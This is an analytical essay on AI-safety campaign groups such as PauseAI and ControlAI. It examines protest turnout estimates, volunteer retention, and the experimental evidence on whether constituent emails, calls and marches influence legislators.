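The June 2025 count of 60 protesters probably overstates how many Londoners would join a PauseAI protest. PauseAI held its first training conference in London that month, for about 60 volunteers from around the world, and da Rui and Fournes list a protest among the conference activities. Many of the protesters may therefore have been conference attendees. Miller intends to pair a protest with a conference again, because people sign up more readily for a conference than for a protest, and organisers can then invite them to both.

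The figure of 1,000 for 21 November 2026 still needs a better source. Mills mentions it in passing in an article published two weeks later about a different march, and adds that PauseAI described the rally as its largest to date, so the number may be PauseAI's own. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report from London by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, says "hundreds" walked from the BBC to the entrance of Downing Street. Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026) also says "hundreds", but its account is so similar that it probably comes from the agency's report. Since "hundreds" could mean 300 or 900, these sources support only an estimate of several hundred, possibly 1,000.

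Two weeks later Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug marched along the same route, so photographs and figures from the two marches are easy to confuse. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and data centres as grievances, and does not mention extinction or a pause. That march was a protest against AI, but its headcount does not belong in the AI safety groups' turnout.

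Stockholm may be the most surprising entry. *Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten* (Hådén, 2026), an opinion piece from PauseAI's Swedish chapter, had announced demonstrations for that Saturday. "Up to 800" is a maximum, but Stockholm has about a million inhabitants and London about nine million, so even 400 people would be a larger share of the city's population than 1,000 in London. In mid-2026 Miller still wrote that London had consistently held larger AI protests than any other city.

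In San Francisco, where several of the companies have their offices, the crowds were smaller. The two dozen people outside OpenAI were part of a walkout in 50 American cities and on college campuses. Irreplaceable, a group that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions started in August 2026, organised the walkout. If every city had drawn two dozen people, the national total would have been about 1,200, but the number of cities is not evidence that they did. PauseAI US invited supporters to its "largest demonstration ever" outside the Capitol in April 2026, but that phrase was a prediction rather than a headcount.

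### How to count a crowd

The usual method for a standing crowd goes back to Herbert Jacobs, who taught journalism at Berkeley in the 1960s and could watch student rallies from an office window. The paving of the plaza below formed a grid. Jacobs counted the people in a few squares and multiplied by the number of squares that the crowd filled. In general:

people = area filled ÷ area per person

Jacobs's rule of thumb was ten square feet per person in a loose crowd and four and a half in a tight one, so a wrong guess about density can more than double the estimate. At ten square feet each, 300 people fill slightly more than a tennis court, and 1,000 fill about three and a half. Crowds this small hardly need a formula, because anyone could count the heads in a clear overhead photograph.

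Marches are harder because people join and leave along the way. One remedy is to stand at a narrow point with a hand counter and click once for each person who passes. This misses anyone who left earlier or joined later, so careful counters use two points and ask a sample of people at the second whether they also passed the first:

total = passed first point + passed second point − passed both

Suppose 260 people pass the first point and 280 the second, and 80% of those asked at the second had also passed the first. Then 224 people passed both, and the total is 316. (Someone who joined after the first point and left before the second is still missing.)

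No group has described a count of this kind. Miller says PauseAI UK's figures are rough estimates of the largest number of people present at one time. By February 2026 the march had become too long for anyone to see all at once, and Miller considers the figure of 300 highly uncertain.

Estimates of turnout at the February march differ mostly because some cover the peak and others the whole day. PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300 people" in its press release that day. Transformer reported an estimate of 300 at the peak, and 500 from Pull The Plug for the whole day, including an indoor assembly afterwards. The estimates of 300 and 500 can both be right, because some people come only for the start and others only for the end. A media volunteer who marched remembered "thousands of other people" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), which can't be reconciled with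 the other figures. Someone in the middle of a march sees only the people nearby, and neither organiser gave a figure in the thousands, though both had every reason to welcome one.

Möller (2026), in the list *Här är de största demonstrationerna i Sverige* ("Here are the largest demonstrations in Sweden"), warns that organisers very commonly give higher figures than the police and advises readers to be very sceptical of all such numbers. PauseAI UK's figure for February was the lowest that anyone published, which is some reason to trust its other figures. A police estimate would help with the two later London marches. Mills reports that the Metropolitan Police watched the December march, but gives no police count.

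### Sharing the credit for a joint march

Miller wrote that PauseAI and Pull The Plug supporters marched in equal numbers in February, which would make PauseAI's share about 150 of the 300 marchers. Someone else who had looked at the sign-ups guessed that Pull The Plug supporters outnumbered PauseAI's three to one, which would make PauseAI's share 75. But when asked, Miller recalled that PauseAI had received more sign-ups than Pull The Plug, and added that 150 was probably a little low because many people came for both groups.

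Marshals could have avoided the disagreement by asking every fifth marcher which group had brought them, with "both" as a possible answer. Sixty answers would have given a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, small enough to tell whether a group had brought half the marchers or a quarter.

Not everyone on a march shares the organisers' main concern. Transformer's reporter met three picture-book makers who were angry that AI companies had copied their work, and heard many people bring up data centres and water, while one man mentioned extinction. The call to attend had evidently reached well beyond people who follow AI news. That is an achievement for PauseAI, but it makes the crowd a poor measure of how many Londoners fear human extinction.

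Da Rui and Fournes report that at the closing assembly, people who had come because of AI's present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". An attendee disputed this in a comment under their essay, writing that participants sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, and that nobody seemed to change their mind. Before the march began, the organising groups had already agreed to demand a pause. The attendee also heard a PauseAI speaker who never mentioned extinction, whereas Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders spoke of existential risk. Both could be true, since there were several speakers at several stops. A show of hands at the start and end of the assembly would have tested whether participants' views had converged.

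### Do the protests double every seven months?

In the same mid-2026 review, Miller wrote that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had grown very roughly exponentially, doubling about every seven months. Two turnouts are enough to calculate a doubling time:

doubling time = months between them ÷ log₂(later turnout ÷ earlier turnout)

The result depends heavily on which figures go in.

| Earlier turnout | Later turnout | Months between | Doubling time |
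|---|---|---|---|
| 60, June 2025 | 300, February 2026 | 8 | 3.4 months |
| 60, June 2025 | 150, PauseAI's half of the February march | 8 | 6 months |
| 300, February 2026 | 1,000, November 2026 | 9 | 5 months |
| 300, February 2026 | 500, one reading of "hundreds" | 9 | 12 months |

A doubling time of seven months is within this range, but so are several others. At that rate, a turnout of 300 in February would grow to a little over 700 by late November, which fits "hundreds" and is not far from 1,000. The November march is the better test because it took place after Miller made the claim. Protests have clearly grown, but two or three good turnouts are too few to establish a growth rate.

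A commenter on Miller's review assumed, for the sake of argument, that attendance doubles every seven months. It would then be about 600 in October 2026 and about 10,000 by February 2029, a hundredth of the million-person march Miller had sketched. Such a march would therefore depend almost entirely on an AI disaster that frightens the public without destroying it, with little contribution from the growth trend. The commenter gave such a disaster a 10% chance, and Miller thought 30% more reasonable.

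The commenter also questioned the data, arguing that turnout at a February 2025 protest was well below the trend and that the joint march a year later made the trend look stronger than it was. Miller conceded most of this, saying that the seven-month figure was not meant to be precise and that the point was only that protests were growing at an increasing rate. Miller granted that 300 might overstate the trend, but said sign-ups for PauseAI alone had risen similarly.

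Miller's explanation for the small protest in February 2025 weakens the claim more than the objection did. Miller was busy and put much less work into organising it, and finds that turnout always depends strongly on that work. If so, the series measures the organisers' effort as well as the public's concern. PauseAI UK had far more staff and volunteer time in 2026 than in 2024, which must account for part of the growth in its protests, and that effort can't double every seven months for long.

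### Volunteers who stay

PauseAI publishes more about its training than about what participants do afterwards. Its second conference, in Brussels in February 2026, drew about 80 people from fifteen countries. According to da Rui and Fournes, within weeks participants had founded a Belgian chapter, held the largest AI safety events in Czechia that year and started a group of volunteer lawyers, and the German chapter had gained another full-time organiser. These are good results for a weekend event, but they don't show how many participants did nothing afterwards. That number could be ten or 60, and PauseAI could find out by emailing everyone who attended.

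The most useful figures on volunteers' time come from Miller, who gave them only because the same commenter asked. About 20 people in Britain spend more than three hours a month on PauseAI's behind-the-scenes work, not counting time at events. Perhaps 100 will fairly reliably turn up or take part when the chapter asks. The 20 contribute at least 60 hours a month between them, and 60 hours is less than half of one full-time job. These numbers are modest for a group that co-organised a march of 300, but they are close to a count of active members, which makes them more useful to a donor than a count of Discord accounts.

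Growing from 20 dedicated volunteers to the 10,000 in Miller's future scenario would take nine doublings, or a little over five years at seven months each. Miller gave this a 20% chance of happening before AI transforms society, rising to about 50% if the chapter had ten staff. For this estimate, Miller redefined a dedicated volunteer as someone who gives five hours a month, including events. Some of the 100 people who come when asked might qualify, so the starting point could be well above 20.

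There are no figures on drop-out. Da Rui and Fournes write that newcomers who get real responsibility for a clearly limited task "tend to stay", and Miller credits social events with keeping people involved for months or years. Both claims are plausible but unquantified. PauseAI UK has built a platform on which volunteers claim tasks and record their progress, and PauseAI is considering it for the whole federation. The platform may make it possible to calculate retention, which requires only a record of who completed a task each month.

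Until then, there are individual stories. A software developer who commented under da Rui and Fournes's essay had heard about the danger on podcasts in 2025. In January 2026 he watched a recorded talk from PauseAI's first conference and joined its Discord server. In February he went to Brussels, where he first met other people who shared his worry. By March he had left his job to volunteer full-time. His story can't be taken as typical, because people who tried PauseAI for a week and lost interest have little reason to comment on its fundraising appeal.

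People's reasons for joining probably affect how long they stay. The PauseAI Australia director estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. When someone raises data centres, for example, the director said organisers keep to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction. A volunteer who joined to fight a data centre may not put up with that for long. PauseAI's 2026 campaign on employment deliberately uses worries about jobs to start a conversation about catastrophe, so it should attract more people whose main concern is not extinction. A chapter could compare how long the two groups stay by asking each newcomer one question about why they joined.

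### A retention table

A hypothetical group records how many people join each month and how many of them are active one, three and six months later. It counts people as active if they attended an event or completed a task in that month. In March the group holds a large march. It compiles these figures into a table at the end of September, when the April recruits have not yet reached six months.

| Month of joining | Joined | Active after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
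|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 80 (40%) | 50 (25%) | 40 (20%) |
| February | 200 | 78 (39%) | 48 (24%) | 38 (19%) |
| March | 600 | 180 (30%) | 72 (12%) | 48 (8%) |
| April | 200 | 80 (40%) | 52 (26%) | – |

The march tripled the number of people who joined but produced only about ten more lasting volunteers than an ordinary month. Perhaps the marchers were less committed, or perhaps the group could make only 200 welcome calls a month and the other 400 people gave up waiting. These explanations call for opposite decisions. A group could tell them apart by choosing at random which marchers to call first, then comparing those who got a prompt call with those who didn't.

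Of the 1,000 people who joined from January to March, 126 (about 13%) were still active after six months, compared with 20% of those who joined in January alone. April's retention has been as good as January's at every point so far, which suggests that the group is not getting worse at keeping people. The pooled figure is misleading because comparing it with January's might give that impression.

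Retention also determines how large a group can get. Suppose that 40 people from each month's intake become established volunteers, and that 5% of all established volunteers leave every month. The group grows until the losses equal the gains:

eventual size = new established volunteers per month ÷ share lost per month = 40 ÷ 0.05 = 800

If the group cut its monthly losses from 5% to 4%, it would level off at 1,000. To reach and hold that number through recruitment alone, it would need a quarter more newcomers each month than it gets now.

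### Broad reach or deep organising?

In 2026 AI campaigners continued the old dispute over broad reach and deep organising in the comments under da Rui and Fournes's essay. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, thought PauseAI was well worth funding but wondered why it attracted so little visible support. The Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence had gathered far more backing than a similar one from PauseAI, and the commenter recalled that ControlAI had 100,000 newsletter subscribers. It seemed to the commenter that people agreed with a pause but did not want to be associated with PauseAI.

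PauseAI replied that the commenter had mistaken low reach for low reputation. It said that the Future of Life Institute had spent $17 million in 2024 and that ControlAI's budget was about ten times its own. It also called the other groups' work different and "shallower", which it meant as a description, not an insult. It said that signatures and subscriptions were the most visible kind of support, and that it was building the support beneath them by developing people who make the issue their own and persuade those they know.

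*The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) provides the best evidence that a large online membership can produce little further participation. It uses complete records from the Save Darfur "Cause" on Facebook, a page that people joined to oppose the killing in western Sudan. About 1.2 million people joined between 2007 and 2010. Of these, 99.76% never gave money through the page, and 72% never recruited anyone. The page raised less than $100,000 in all, while the Save Darfur Coalition's direct mail raised more than $1 million in a single year. The study covers only what members did on Facebook, so it would miss someone who joined the page and then went to a rally.

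ControlAI's subscribers don't quite fit this pattern, since up to about 15% of them may have written to a lawmaker. But writing with a one-minute tool takes about as much effort as inviting a friend on Facebook, which 28% of the Darfur members did. Hardly any of them went on to give money. ControlAI therefore can't infer much from a high rate of easy actions about how many of its subscribers would do something harder.

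PauseAI relies more on Doug McAdam (1986), whose *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* examined Freedom Summer, the 1964 project that took mostly white northern students to Mississippi to register Black voters. Of the 959 accepted applicants whose forms McAdam found, 720 went and 239, a quarter, withdrew. The forms asked about applicants' reasons, their past activism and the people they wanted to keep informed, so McAdam could compare the two groups using answers they gave before anyone knew who would drop out. Both groups believed in the cause about equally, but those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more close ties to others who were going.

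Da Rui and Fournes conclude that PauseAI should recruit through friendships and local groups. They also cite the sociologist Damon Centola's theory of complex contagion, which holds that people need encouragement from several trusted contacts before they take a risky or demanding public stand. Seeing an advertisement several times doesn't have the same effect. This seems right to me for demanding commitments, such as leading a local group or risking arrest with StopAI. The argument is weaker for PauseAI's ordinary activities, because a Saturday march in London carries none of the danger of Mississippi in 1964, where three civil rights workers were murdered as the project began. McAdam also studied only people who had already applied, so conviction may be what makes people apply even if it doesn't distinguish those who go from those who withdraw. The software developer who left his job, for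 example, came to PauseAI through podcasts and a video, and meeting people in Brussels persuaded him to stay.

Hahrie Han's *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) compares highly active local chapters with less active ones in two national associations, one for environmentalists and one for doctors. Han observed and surveyed the chapters, and also ran field experiments with different ways of asking members to act. Han distinguishes mobilising, which means getting as many people as possible to take an action without trying to change them, from organising, which means teaching members to lead and giving them responsibility for others. The most active chapters did both, while the less active ones tended to rely on mobilising alone or on a few experts working by themselves.

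Han studied only two associations, and good organisers could as easily be the result of a lively town as the cause of a lively chapter. Still, the result doesn't support choosing one strategy over the other, and neither PauseAI nor ControlAI has done so. PauseAI's email tool is pure mobilising, and ControlAI has begun to set up local chapters.

PauseAI may well be doing deeper work than ControlAI, but it has published less evidence of depth than ControlAI has of reach. Deeper work also doesn't necessarily produce more committed people. If ControlAI's roughly 50,000 British subscribers were as passive as the Darfur page's members, and only 0.24% of them ever gave money or substantial effort, that would still be 120 people, slightly more than the 100 PauseAI UK can count on to turn up. But many of PauseAI's 100 have met, and someone knows whom to call.

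## Does constituent contact move legislators? Experiments and staff surveys

The best evidence that constituent contact moves legislators comes from two randomised trials in American state legislatures, where a few emails or phone calls from constituents raised support for a bill by an estimated 12 to 20 percentage points. Both trials were small, and the bills, which concerned smoking and bullying, were low-profile. The other older experiments on contact or protest did not concern AI either. No published trial appears to have picked legislators at random to hear from constituents about AI, so AI campaigns have to extrapolate from other issues.

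### Emails in New Hampshire, calls in Michigan

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran the earlier trial with a New Hampshire coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces, and published it in 2009. The coalition asked its supporters to email legislators, but its software sent their messages only to legislators whom Bergan had picked at random, leaving the others as a control group. In MSUToday's *Ask the expert*, Bergan estimates that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. They had no effect on procedural votes.

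The targeted legislators received only about three emails each, but a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and probably gets little mail about most bills.

The sample was 120 legislators, according to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide for campaigners. (The guide treats these as the whole legislature, but New Hampshire has 424 legislators, so they can only have been some of them.) If 60 were in each group, and about half of them voted yes, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be:

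√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/60 + 1/60)) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points

By this rough calculation, the true effect could plausibly lie between about 2 and 38 points, though Bergan's own statistical model may have been more precise. The trial is decent evidence that the emails had an effect, but the size of that effect remains very uncertain.

In 2011 Bergan and Rick Cole tested phone calls with a Michigan coalition that wanted to require every school to have an anti-bullying policy. Bergan describes the method in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015). A consulting firm called voters in the targeted districts, read them a short description of the bill and asked if they would urge their legislator to support it. The firm connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office. Targeted legislators were to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks, and the control group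 none. On the final vote, the targeted legislators were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

All 148 members of the Michigan legislature took part. If the four groups were equal in size, 111 legislators were due to receive calls, and a 12-point effect amounts to about 13 extra votes. Bergan and Cole sorted legislators by party, chamber and past votes on bullying before assigning them to groups, which made the comparison more precise, but the result still depends on how about a dozen people voted.

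Bergan reports that once a legislator received any calls, the number of calls made no difference. If this were generally true, campaign groups could stop counting messages after the first twenty or so per legislator. But the trial could easily have missed a real difference, because with about 37 legislators in each group, chance alone could produce a 15-point gap between the 22-call and 65-call groups. *Writing your representatives*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reviews both trials, makes the same objection and adds that the 65-call group showed the weakest effect, though the difference was not statistically significant.

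Bergan had expected calls to have a larger effect than emails. The conclusion of the New Hampshire paper, reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), cites polls in which legislators paid more attention to calls and visits. The Michigan effect was eight points smaller, but in samples of this size that difference between the two states means very little.

Bergan also warns that contact should matter less on issues that are better known and more divisive. Bullying got little press coverage, and the parties had not taken clear positions on it, although some Republicans and at least one conservative Christian group opposed the bill. ControlAI's early British campaign was similar, since hardly any MP had a public position on superintelligence in 2024. By September 2026 the government had rejected a ban, so a governing-party MP who gets an email asking for one now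 has a party line to weigh against it.

### When lobbyists do the asking

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments in two state legislatures for *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) and found no effect in any of them. Lobbyists, rather than constituents, contacted the legislators. One was a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues, one worked for a private college, and one was president of a trade association for colleges. Each gave randomly chosen legislators factual information about a bill or budget item. The ranges in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

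| Date | Who made contact | Legislators in experiment | Sign of support | Effect, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | veterans' advocate | 81 | co-sponsoring a bill | −1.2 | −5.3 to +2.9 |
| March 2016 | legislature's own staffer | the same 81 | co-sponsoring a bill | +4.0 | −2.1 to +10.1 |
| May 2016 | college's lobbyist | 210 | a tweet | −1.4 | −4.1 to +1.3 |
| January 2017 | college's lobbyist | 206 | a tweet | −0.9 | −4.2 to +2.4 |
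| March 2018 | trade association president | 196 | a tweet | 0 | nobody tweeted |

For the veterans' advocate and the college's lobbyist, the ranges are narrow enough to rule out an effect as large as the 12 points found in Michigan. The legislators also already knew the advocate, and he met 22 of the 24 assigned to him in person.

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a neutral staffer more than an outside advocate, because the same briefings worked when a legislative staffer gave them. Their figures support this only weakly. In the raw data, legislators whom the staffer briefed backed bills about 10 points more often than the control group, but the staffer happened to get more of the popular bills. Correcting for this cuts the estimate to 4 points, and the true effect could easily be zero. Zelizer found a clearer effect with the same staffer a year earlier, which is better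 support for the conclusion.

Two of the null results are weak evidence about whether contact itself works, because the control group was contacted too. In May 2016 and January 2017 the college's lobbyist emailed every legislator to ask for a supportive tweet, but only the treated group also got a page of research. These experiments therefore tested whether the research made the request more effective, and it didn't.

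These results may also differ from Bergan's partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. A legislator has to vote one way or the other when a bill reaches the floor, so a small nudge can decide the vote. Few legislators ever tweet about a budget item, and about 97% of those in the control groups of the college experiments did not.

The best clue that the sender matters is an experiment by Alan Yan (2020). As Camp and colleagues summarise it, a call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents increased support. A constituent's call may be the first sign that any voter has noticed the bill, whereas a lobbyist's call shows only that an organisation wants something, which the legislator already knew.

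ControlAI's briefings look more like the lobbyists' visits than like Bergan's phone calls, yet nearly half of the uncommitted lawmakers it briefed went on to sign its statement. The two results are compatible because ControlAI has no control group, and its figure combines the effect of the briefing with the effect of being asked to sign. Hardly any MP would have signed unprompted, so the approach as a whole clearly worked. Nobody has tested how many would have signed after a short email with the statement attached. ControlAI could find out by sending only the email to a random half of its next hundred lawmakers and offering the rest a briefing as usual.

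### 81 million messages

Members of Congress represent far more people than state legislators do and receive far more mail. *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Noveck's written testimony to a House subcommittee in December 2025, puts the total at more than 81 million communications a year, including tour requests and requests for help with personal problems. That figure was already circulating in 2023, so it is probably not a new count. It works out to an average of about 151,000 a year for each of the 535 members.

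ControlAI's American supporters sent roughly 150,000 messages in fourteen months, or about 129,000 a year, which is 0.16% of the total. The next table assumes that each visit to ControlAI's tool produced one message to the visitor's representative and one to each of their senators.

| | Per year | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| All communications, average member of Congress | 151,000 | 2,900 |
| ControlAI's messages, average senator | 860 | 16 |
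| ControlAI's messages, average House member | 99 | 2 |

An office that sorts its mail by subject would see 99 letters on superintelligence by the end of the year, which might be more than it receives on many better-known subjects. Without sorting, two messages a week among 2,900 would be easy to miss.

Nobody knows how the state results scale up to Congress, so it is unclear whether 99 is enough. If the absolute number matters, a U.S. House member needs only the 22 calls that worked in Michigan, and ControlAI passed that level long ago. If legislators respond to the share of their constituents who write, the threshold is much higher. A congressional district has about 760,000 residents, roughly eight times as many as a Michigan state House district, so Michigan's 22 calls correspond to about 185, and New Hampshire's three emails correspond to about 760. ControlAI's yearly total is below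 both figures, and supporters spread it over twelve months instead of the two weeks before a vote.

*Writing your representatives* scales up trial results by population, then doubles the number of messages required because members of Congress hear from more people and more lobbyists. It estimates that about 19,000 messages would have a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress. The post values the effort needed to change one federal outcome at about $58 million, mostly in volunteers' time, and the effort for a California bill at $3.1 million. If state campaigns are that much cheaper, ControlAI's focus on Congress is an expensive choice, though a state cannot sign an international treaty. The estimate rests on two trials with one bill each, and the post presents it as a weakly to moderately held view.

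Nobody appears to have repeated Bergan's trial in Congress. The nearest experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016), tested access. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told some offices that the attendees were donors and told the others only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and their senior aides were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew the attendees were donors. Constituents can get a meeting without being identified as donors, but often with junior staff.

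Contact can also have only a limited effect, because legislators mostly vote according to their own views. Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 votes by legislators in ten states with opinion in their districts and found that the votes matched district opinion 66% of the time. Legislators' ideology explained their votes better than constituents' opinion did, and legislators in competitive seats were not reliably more responsive. Voters seem to get representation mainly by electing people who already agree with them. This favours campaigns on new subjects, where ideology gives legislators less guidance, and gives AI groups a reason to work on elections as well as on sitting members.

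### What congressional staff say, and what they get wrong

In 2011 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, published a survey that asked staff how much influence various kinds of contact would have on an undecided member. Visits from constituents ranked first, with 97% of staff saying they would have at least some influence. For personalised emails, the figure was 88%. Claypool's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* cites this figure to encourage people to write. For form emails, it was 51%, and about 1% of staff thought they had a lot of influence.

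The ranking is plausible, but the percentages are probably too high, because few aides would say that letters from voters make no difference. *Writing your representatives* reports that lobbyists said lawmakers listen to them more than to constituents, but lobbyists also have an interest in believing this.

The Congressional Management Foundation is blunter about form emails in *Advocacy organizations are focusing on ease and efficiency when lobbying Congress* than in its own survey. It writes that mass emails can help a member defend a decision already made, and sometimes raise a neglected issue, but seldom change anyone's mind. The foundation showed such evidence to the head of one association's grassroots work, who replied, "my boss likes to see numbers". Even though a message total counts actions, it can be a vanity metric if the organisation chose the action because it was easy to count.

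In another survey, about 70% of congressional offices said that fewer than 50 personalised messages would be enough to make an undecided member consider a request. ControlAI has about 345 subscribers in an average House district, so about one in seven would have to write their own message to reach 50. That seems achievable in some districts, but it requires much more effort from subscribers than sending a prewritten message.

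Staff are also unreliable judges of what voters want. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) asked senior aides to estimate support in their own district or state for policies such as background checks on gun buyers and limits on carbon emissions. They compared the answers with estimates from large opinion polls. Staff made systematic errors, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger ones. Many also assumed that constituents shared their own views. Only about a hundred of Congress's senior aides took part.

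If an office misjudges what its voters think, a campaign that supplies credible information could correct these errors and change how the member votes. Butler and Nickerson tested whether such information changes votes in New Mexico in 2008 (*Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*). They polled 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

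AI campaigners could do the same. A poll of one district costs money but needs no volunteers, and it represents people who would never write. Polls already find that large majorities are worried about AI, so district results would probably help the campaigns. But a legislator may reasonably suspect that few of the people who agree with a poll question would change their vote over the issue. Letters that take effort to write provide some evidence that their senders would.

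### When a letter costs nothing to send

Economists would call a letter a costly signal. Suppose that writing takes an hour. Someone who is terrified of superintelligence thinks the hour well spent, while someone who is mildly uneasy does not bother. In general, a letter separates the two groups when:

value of writing to a mildly concerned person < cost of writing < value of writing to a strongly concerned person

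If a tool lets people write to a legislator in one minute, both groups may find it worth doing. If both groups write, the legislator can no longer tell them apart.

The political scientist John Cluverius argues that this has already happened. In *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017), he surveyed state legislators and found that the volume of messages had no effect on how they responded to prominent issues and a negative effect on obscure ones. He expected trust in the source to matter instead. Drawing on this work, the Public Affairs Council warned in *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’* that more emails make legislators less likely to take a campaign seriously, though it admitted that this was an oversimplification.

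The negative effect on obscure issues seems to contradict Bergan, who also studied obscure bills, but the two studies measured different things. Bergan compared the effect of a few messages with none and observed votes, while Cluverius asked about message volume in a survey. A legislator might well respond to three emails about an unfamiliar bill but be irritated by three hundred, suspecting that a lobbying firm had produced them.

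Recent testimony suggests that offices have become more sceptical since then. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Neblo (2025) told the same House subcommittee that heard from Noveck that digital tools make it easier to write but can make messages seem less authentic to staff. *Constituent Engagement Survey Results* (Moses, Neblo and Minozzi, 2025) reports that 22% of American adults surveyed that autumn said they had contacted a member of Congress in the past year. People overstate how often they do this, and Neblo thinks the true figure is closer to one in seven. Of those who reported contact, half had sent an email, a fifth had used an advocacy group's website or app, and a tenth had visited an office.

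Noveck testified that software can now remove identical submissions, group similar ones and summarise thousands of comments in minutes. Noveck proposed that committees try this for public comments on hearings and bills, and did not claim that members' offices already handle their mail this way. If offices start to, bulk campaigns would face a further problem, because a thousand copies of one template could become a single line in a summary, perhaps with a count.

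Campaigns can avoid this by making every letter different, which AI also makes easy. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2023), in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, tested whether legislators would notice AI-written emails. They sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 state legislators on subjects such as guns and schools. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, generated the rest. The reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for the GPT-3 emails.

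A reply is a weak measure, since many offices answer almost everything, and Kreps and Kriner did not look at votes. Their result still undermines the advice to personalise. Staff value a personalised email because it suggests that a voter thought about the subject, but current models write much better than GPT-3, so an aide can no longer infer this from the text alone. Tools that draft a different message for each supporter, as the Future of Life Institute's does, will get past a filter for duplicates, but they also speed up the loss of trust. Phone calls and visits are harder to automate convincingly, which is probably a better reason to prefer them now than the 2011 survey.

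Some forms of care still seem to help. Bergan and two colleagues asked local officials across the United States to judge a hypothetical email about the minimum wage. Bergan told MSUToday that officials rated writers who disagreed with them lower on every measure, including sincerity and understanding. Writers who summarised and cited a study got more credit for understanding the issue, while those who only said they had read a lot got a smaller boost. AI campaigners often write to politicians who think extinction is far-fetched, so a good citation may be worth including, although a language model can add one too.

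### Getting supporters to write

*Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, tested an earlier step, whether supporters who receive an email go on to write to their MP. The researchers worked in 2019 with Britain's main anti-Brexit organisation, whose website had a tool for writing to MPs. In an experiment on 119,362 supporters, the organisation sent one of four messages, chosen at random, to those whose MP disagreed with them. The study did not track what MPs did about the letters. ControlAI could use the same design on its British list.

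The wording of such appeals may matter a great deal for campaigns about catastrophe. 50CAN describes experiments by Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline, who emailed 101,451 people on an environmental group's list. Some received the group's usual message, and others received it with an added paragraph on how climate change threatened their health or food. The added paragraph made people more concerned but less likely to sign a petition, by 13% for health and 15% for food. In a later experiment on 100,708 people, describing the harm of inaction reduced signatures, while describing the benefits of action increased them. Levine and Kline think threats to people's own resources make them less generous with their time.

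Warnings of extinction may work differently, because extinction threatens everyone at once and the request is usually to stop something. Still, ControlAI and PauseAI should worry that their most persuasive message may not be the one that gets people to act. If a message raised agreement but reduced the number of letters people sent, it would look like a success in an opinion poll. Either group could check by sending two versions of its next appeal.

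### Numbers, unity and commitment

PauseAI believes that letters and marches work by showing how much voters care. This view draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that protesters influence those in power by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. PauseAI takes this to mean that numbers and commitment matter more than polish.

Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, put Tilly's four qualities to the test. In spring 2015 they visited 269 Belgian politicians, almost all of them members of the national or regional parliaments, and showed each one two invented television reports about a demonstration for fairer treatment of asylum seekers. About 65% of those they approached took part, which is remarkable for such a busy group. The reports lasted about a minute and differed only in how they portrayed the march:

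| Quality | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | about 500 people, fewer than expected | more than 5,000, more than expected |
| Unity | everyone had their own reason for coming | everyone made the same demand |
| Worthiness | broken shop windows and arrests | calm and peaceful |
| Commitment | no further action planned | already the second march, with another the next week |

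After each report, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how important they found the issue, how far they agreed with the protesters and whether they would act on it. Numbers and unity had the strongest effects and influenced all three ratings. Worthiness affected only agreement, and commitment affected only how important the issue seemed. The politicians' existing views on asylum strongly influenced all three ratings, but the protest had additional effects.

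The experiment supports half of PauseAI's argument, that numbers matter. Commitment had much less effect than Tilly's theory would suggest, at least in the mild forms tested, a second march and a raised fist. A news report that someone had gone to jail for the cause might have had a larger effect, or might have made the protesters seem less worthy. The experiment didn't include letters, so it can't show whether marchers influence legislators more than good arguments do.

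PauseAI should pay more attention to the result on unity, since Tilly's theory gives unity equal standing and the London march of February 2026 lacked it. The marchers had mixed grievances, very much like the protesters in the low-unity version that the Belgian politicians saw. A coalition with broader aims brings PauseAI more marchers but less unity. Wouters and Walgrave found both qualities persuasive, but did not test how many extra marchers would make up for a confused message.

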